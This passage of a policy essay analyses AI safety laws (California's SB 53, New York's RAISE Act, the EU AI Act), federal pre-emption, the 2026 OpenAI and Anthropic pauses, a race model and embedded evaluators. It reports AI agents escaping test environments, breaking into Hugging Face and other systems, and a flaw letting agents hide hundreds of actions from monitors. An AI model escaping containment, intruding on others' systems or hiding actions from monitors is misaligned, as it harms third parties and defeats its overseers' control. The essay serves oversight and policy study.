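Other parts of the Act help outsiders detect breaches. A large lab must publish a report with each new model, describing its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. It must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. The Act also protects certain employees who report dangers to the authorities. OpenAI's safety researchers knew how little of the promised computing power they were getting, but they had no comparable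 protection in 2023. The Act might not cover a promise of computing power anyway.

A lab can change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. On a literal reading, a lab could loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change and its reasons on 31 March. By contrast, Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to change only after a two-year delay. The duty to give reasons still has some value. If OpenAI had put its promise to step aside for a safer rival in its framework, it would have had to explain why it dropped the promise.

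Only the state's attorney general can sue for breaches of the framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes. A six-month delay might cost it $6.7 billion, and fines would reach that amount only if a court found at least 6,700 violations. If courts count each unsafe release as one violation, the fine will matter mainly because it officially establishes that the lab broke its word.

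### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian model, while the EU's AI Act goes further.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | The same | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever the lab has promised |
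| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

New York's 2025 bill, as the legislature originally passed it, would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed both the ban and the larger fines before the law was final.

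EU law requires labs to reduce risk whether or not they have promised to, so a lab cannot comply just by keeping a weak promise. Most leading labs comply through a code of practice, which Meta refused to sign in 2025. Under the code, labs still write their own frameworks, but they must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Commission can question that judgement, restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it.

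A fine of 3% of revenue would currently cost Anthropic about $2 billion. Even if the fine were certain, the left side of the keeping condition, S + R + qF ≥ C, would be about $3.5 billion, using the earlier guesses of $0.5 billion for S and $1 billion for R. That is about half of C. The Commission's power to withdraw a model may matter more, since it takes away part of what the lab gained by releasing early. But it affects only European sales, and nobody has yet seen how willing the Commission is to use it against an American company.

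A lab that signs the EU code gives its framework to the Commission and may publish only a summary, whereas California's system depends on outsiders reading the framework. California's approach therefore works better for labs that care about their reputation, and the EU's works better for labs that don't.

### One policy for the law, another for the public

Under SB 53, a lab can be fined for breaking a specific promise but not for describing its "approach" vaguely, so a careful lawyer will prefer the vague description. The lab can keep its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, which it can rewrite without telling the state.

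Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as its voluntary policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode listed this among his reasons to doubt the company. He called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP, the first policy of its kind from any company, and said the framework had "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments", meaning the use of models inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the framework and the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility.

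Calvin's complaint depends on the word "binding". SB 53 requires Anthropic's framework to cover risks from internal use, but a lab can describe how it thinks about those risks without promising any particular safeguard. This matters a good deal because Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for automated AI research. Its plan to monitor all internal AI development by January is in the voluntary policy, so if Calvin is right, California could not fine the company for missing that date.

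Wanting flexibility is reasonable, since Anthropic set one of its early triggers too low. But SB 53 already lets a lab change its framework at once and explain the change within 30 days, so a lab that needs flexibility has more reason to file a strict framework and amend it than to file a loose one.

SB 53 still applies in part to the voluntary policy, because it also forbids materially misleading statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk, wherever the lab makes them. Anthropic could be liable if it claimed to monitor all its internal AI development when it did not, but probably would not be liable for missing a target it had described as a goal.

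OpenAI also now has two documents, its older Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026. The newer one assigns each new model a level from one to three in four categories of risk. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian report based on Fortune, the Midas Project says OpenAI published no such levels for GPT-5.6 or for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September. OpenAI denies breaking the law. It evaluated both models under the Preparedness Framework, which it still treats as the basis of its safety work, and it says the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations.

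Here the legal document may be stricter, because it has a category for loss of control over a model, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess separately. That makes it harder to argue that labs always write the weaker text for the law. Having two documents also creates a different problem, because if OpenAI can answer a complaint about one framework by pointing to its work under the other, a regulator first has to establish which one the company was following. The outcome may then depend on whether the newer framework requires OpenAI to publish the levels or only to assign them.

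The Midas Project filed its first complaint under SB 53 in February, over the disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report published with the model, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI therefore explained its rule just when the rule would have delayed a release. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 does not require this for safety frameworks. No ruling or penalty appears to have followed the complaint.

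### California sues OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta's largest case so far arose from an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

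Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also says that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

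These older laws offer remedies beyond SB 53's fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Such an order could cost a lab far more than $1 million, and a judge can enforce it if the lab disobeys.

The case is also evidence about q, the chance that somebody enforces a promise. California had reasons to be lenient. Bonta had let OpenAI restructure a year earlier in exchange for commitments that included staying in the state. AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the boom helped to turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Wyoming, under less pressure, let coal companies keep mining without valid guarantees. Bonta sued anyway, but the attack at issue had hit a real company and OpenAI itself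 had disclosed it. It is harder to predict whether he would sue a lab that skipped a promised test and harmed nobody. Bonta has a subpoena but still complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency leaves the full extent of its violations unknown.

### Should federal law replace state law?

Federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law. The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither a president nor an agency has the power to override state AI laws.

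Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. In February the White House wrote to a Utah senate leader that a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia was "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. It had passed a house committee without dissent but died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

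In Congress, the leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in 2026. It would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). SB 53 does not give California's attorney general this power, and no lab has given any outsider comparable power over its models.

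In return, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. SB 53 covers these subjects, and the bill could also affect measures such as the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Its effect depends largely on what "new" means. If the word covers only laws passed after the federal one, California would keep SB 53, but Utah could not pass a similar law.

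The industry's main argument is consistency. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel in December that differing state rules burden companies, especially small ones, and that states may define AI products in conflicting ways. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that his examples included online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. The complaint is fair, but it carries less weight for frontier safety, because small businesses do not train models with 10²⁶ operations and New York has copied much of California's approach.

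Fiefia, on the same panel, objected to a proposal to override state laws for three years, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". In June, 203 state lawmakers had signed a letter against a similar freeze. But Fiefia also said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, the subject of SB 53, so not all opponents of pre-emption want the states to be in charge of frontier models.

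Having several enforcers makes it more likely that one of them acts. If three attorneys general each had a 30% chance of suing over a breach, and decided independently, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one would sue. With a single federal enforcer at the same 30%, the lab would be more than twice as likely to avoid a suit. A federal agency with more staff and expertise could do better than 30%, but it could also do much worse under a president who opposes slowing AI down. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes Trump as holding that position.

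Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can veto what they pass. Courts would also have to decide whether the state or federal law is stronger, which would be hard if a state required faster reports but fewer audits.

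Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz found it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others, and thought it would override so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin objected that it seemed to set a very high bar for the government to block a model. In his November essay, Amodei nevertheless asks for more federal regulation than the FRONTIER Act is reported to contain, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He says Anthropic also argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed. A law that binds every lab would address Anthropic's main reason for giving up its pledge to pause, which was that its rivals would carry on. But a lab that helps write the federal law also has a say in which of its existing duties under state law will end.

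## The pauses of 2026: restraint without a binding promise

Amodei wants a law partly because he doubts that voluntary restraint will protect the public if another company carries on. Yet between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work, apparently without an order from any regulator. These pauses are hard to reconcile with the simple view that labs abandon restraint as soon as it puts them at a disadvantage.

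### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

| When | What stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Some of OpenAI's training, including its largest planned run | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment in July | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run |
| Summer | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests | Several weeks |
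| 20 September | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| Late September | OpenAI's public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Shelved |
| November | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |

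Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety in August. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, and it gave the dates in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its own halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Reuters relayed the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the shelved model in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

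OpenAI ended its September pause by restarting training on 1 October, but announced this only on 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it restarted training.

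According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit may remain, and OpenAI decided for itself when the fixes were good enough. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, described flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

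Neither company appears to have cited a clause in its safety policy as the reason for stopping. Those policies mostly concern what models can do, whereas the problem in the summer was that models had escaped environments meant to contain them.

The September pause probably cost OpenAI little revenue, because it covered training and internal use, and customers could keep using the models already on sale. But OpenAI lost research time. If it was three months ahead of a rival, the 11 days were about an eighth of its lead. Shelving a finished model was probably more expensive, although OpenAI had started selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier.

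Anthropic's summer halts overlapped with OpenAI's, but the companies had not agreed to stop together, and each was dealing with its own incidents. In October, when OpenAI had only just restarted, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

### Anthropic's delay after its listing

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Anthropic had raised the standards it had to meet before training, mainly for protecting the model's weights and for alignment. Mathur reported that Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

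The company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety work. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to HuffPost Greece (2026).

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The other reports describe only the delay to pre-training. A release pause would be a bigger step, since a company can delay pre-training one model while selling others it has already trained.

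The delay resembles the 2023 rule that Anthropic had to secure a model's weights before training it, but Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice. Anthropic can shorten or extend it.

Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but would slow down in other ways only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed a model on its own, so either his reading was too strong or the company changed its mind. But the delay departs less from his reading than it seems to. In the essay announcing it, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the six-week delay was shorter than the few months that he thinks often separate the leading American companies.

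The same pattern appears in his plan for models that help to build their successors. Amodei wants a law barring any company's significantly more capable model from contributing to research on future models for its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, with an exception for safety and security work. If a company finished such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of that research about 12% of the time, and a 90-day wait about 75% of the time.

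If a delay loses a fifth of revenue while it lasts, as assumed earlier, six weeks would cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion. Investors did not seem worried. The share price was up 8% during the day at $99, according to *Financial Times* figures in HuffPost Greece. That rise added roughly $130 billion to the company's value.

One day's trading cannot show that investors liked the delay, because other news moves prices too. They may have expected six weeks to make little difference to profits, or seen the repair of 18,000 flaws as good news. But that day's trading weakens the assumption that a listed lab's investors will punish any delay. They might react differently to a delay of six months, or to one that let a rival win Anthropic's customers.

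### A model of the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study why a company might hesitate to slow down alone. In their model, firms compete to build AGI first, and each divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of being first. Putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI leads to a catastrophe, but delays AGI's arrival. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

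The main result is that when more firms take part in the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is riskier. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. They do so because, as Wioletta Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that drops out will suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

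Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Limiting computing power can therefore make AGI less safe in a market with two or three developers. A cautious public project can sometimes help, because private firms may respond by becoming more cautious.

The most important result for promises is that a firm can benefit from a believable commitment to go slower, because its competitors should then slow down too. A much simpler example, with invented numbers, helps show when this works.

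Labs A and B can each be fast or careful. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building AGI first, but a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. A fast lab's AGI causes a catastrophe 20% of the time and a careful lab's 5%. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 100. The table shows A's average result for different sizes of the loss each lab would suffer in a catastrophe.

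| Loss to each lab from a catastrophe | Both careful | A fast, B careful | A careful, B fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.5 | 47 | 2 | 20 |
| 200 | 37.5 | 30 | −15 | 0 |
| 300 | 32.5 | 13 | −32 | −20 |

If the loss is 100, A does better by being fast whatever B does. Even a perfectly reliable promise from B to be careful would only make it easier for A to win. Both labs would prefer to be careful together, but they would need a rule that binds both of them to do it.

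If the loss is 200, A does best by matching B. Once B has convincingly committed to being careful, A has no reason to race, so both get 37.5 instead of 0 without either staking a forfeit. If the loss is 300, two fast labs both expect a net loss, but neither can do better by changing course alone. A would get −32 by becoming careful. It would get −60 by quitting, because B would then certainly win and still cause a catastrophe 20% of the time.

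It is unclear which row describes the real labs. Their leaders say they fear a catastrophe, which suggests the lower rows. But shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so a company run strictly for them might behave as if the loss were small. The example also leaves out uncertainty about what the other lab is doing, which makes caution riskier.

### Promises that depend on rivals

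The natural promise for labs in the lower rows is "we will slow down if you do". In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about slowing down together. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter began from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The project takes this to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, a summary of a video about the letter, the signatories argued that every company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and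 that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked for the ability to slow down later but did not promise to use it.

Critics quickly accused the signatories of virtue signalling, naivety about China and wanting rules that would suit the big companies. The AI Daily Brief also reported the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms can support regulation out of self-interest and still help the public, because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. That answers the accusation of hypocrisy for long pauses but not for short ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic soon showed that a lab can stop for a few weeks without any common rule.

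Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a three-step plan. Companies would host embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic took only the first step without waiting for others.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the research centre GovAI, was more specific about how one company's pause could lead to others. When a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work. Other developers would hear about it and pause related work, and all of them would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The first of the proposal's four versions was voluntary and relied on public pressure. OpenAI's September pause had most of these elements, including the search for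 a fix before restarting, but it lacked a matching pause by other developers, which would have kept OpenAI from losing ground.

A promise that depends on what rivals do works only if each lab can tell what the others are doing. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards, for instance, requires evidence that those competitors have little reason to share, though outside evaluators could supply some of it.

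### What embedded evaluators can do

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally, and others depend on its monitoring and procedures.

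In October, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to Anthropic's internal systems, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what it had to leave out, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

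Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level study narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.

Another partner is Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Anthropic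 itself lists independence among the things an evaluator needs (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

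Altman had promised to match Anthropic by giving evaluators employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the four evaluators good choices but thought the arrangement fell short of this promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Replacing a demanding promise with an easier one in this way is harder to spot than breaking the original promise.

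As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in the Indian Express article *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. Whoever is right, Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

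In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this project began before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them, but the problem is similar.

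McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what was driving the speedup could show others how to go faster, ETV Bharat reported. The concern is reasonable, though it also suits a company with trade secrets to protect. The redactions matter less for promises that depend on rivals, because a competitor deciding whether to slow down needs to know how fast Anthropic is moving, and METR was able to publish that.

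Neither company has described terms that let an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block training, internal use and release, but that would require a law.

Evaluators can still make reputation more effective. In the earlier example, the chance that outsiders would miss a breach or disagree about it cut Anthropic's expected loss from $1.7 billion to $0.5 billion. If evaluators raised the chance that outsiders notice a breach to 95%, and the chance that they then agree it is one to 80%, the expected loss would be $1.3 billion. Adding the $0.5 billion that safety is worth to the company gives $1.8 billion. That is more than the $1.6 billion cost of a six-week delay, so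 Anthropic would keep a promise to delay that long, but it is far too little to make the company keep a promise to delay for six months.

### Why the labs paused

The pauses were short, and they mostly dealt with dangers to the companies themselves. An agent that escapes from OpenAI can break into someone else's computers and expose OpenAI to lawsuits, and a thief who copied Anthropic's weights would have Anthropic's most valuable product. In the keeping condition, S was therefore high and C was low, so a lab would pause even without having promised to. A lab that paused because its model might help someone build a biological weapon would mostly be protecting other people, so it would have less reason to pause. The 2026 pauses are therefore little evidence of what a lab would do in that case.

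Fear of legal trouble explains OpenAI's pauses better than Anthropic's delay. OpenAI stopped work after its agents attacked another company, and when California sued in November, OpenAI responded that it had strengthened its safeguards. Legal pressure cannot be the whole explanation, since the September pause began before California's subpoena. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, although its models had broken into other organisations' systems a few months earlier.

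Publicity clearly played some part in Anthropic's case. Amodei announced the delay in an essay calling for legislation, and said the company's steps demonstrated its belief in the principles he proposed. Even if he is entirely sincere, his strategy of setting an example for other labs depends on them knowing about it. But moving more than 100 people, including senior engineers, is a lot to do for publicity alone.

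Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. It had just raised a great deal of money, and it would not necessarily lose its place among the leaders by waiting six weeks. But METR's finding suggests that Anthropic's research progressed about as much in six weeks of late 2026 as it had in twelve weeks a year earlier, so the delay was more significant than its length suggests.

A delay by a lab that was behind could help to separate these explanations. Such a lab would have no comfortable lead to explain its delay, and it would risk losing investors, staff and more ground. If no incident had come first, fear of liability would also be a weaker explanation. If the lab had told only its evaluators, who confirmed the delay months later, it could hardly have acted for publicity. If all of this were true, conviction would be the most likely reason.

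If a lagging lab kept training, that would be harder to interpret, because its model may be less dangerous and it may have less reason to wait. The fairest comparison would be with a lagging lab whose agents had also escaped onto the internet. If that lab kept training while OpenAI had stopped, it would suggest that OpenAI's restraint depended on having a lead.
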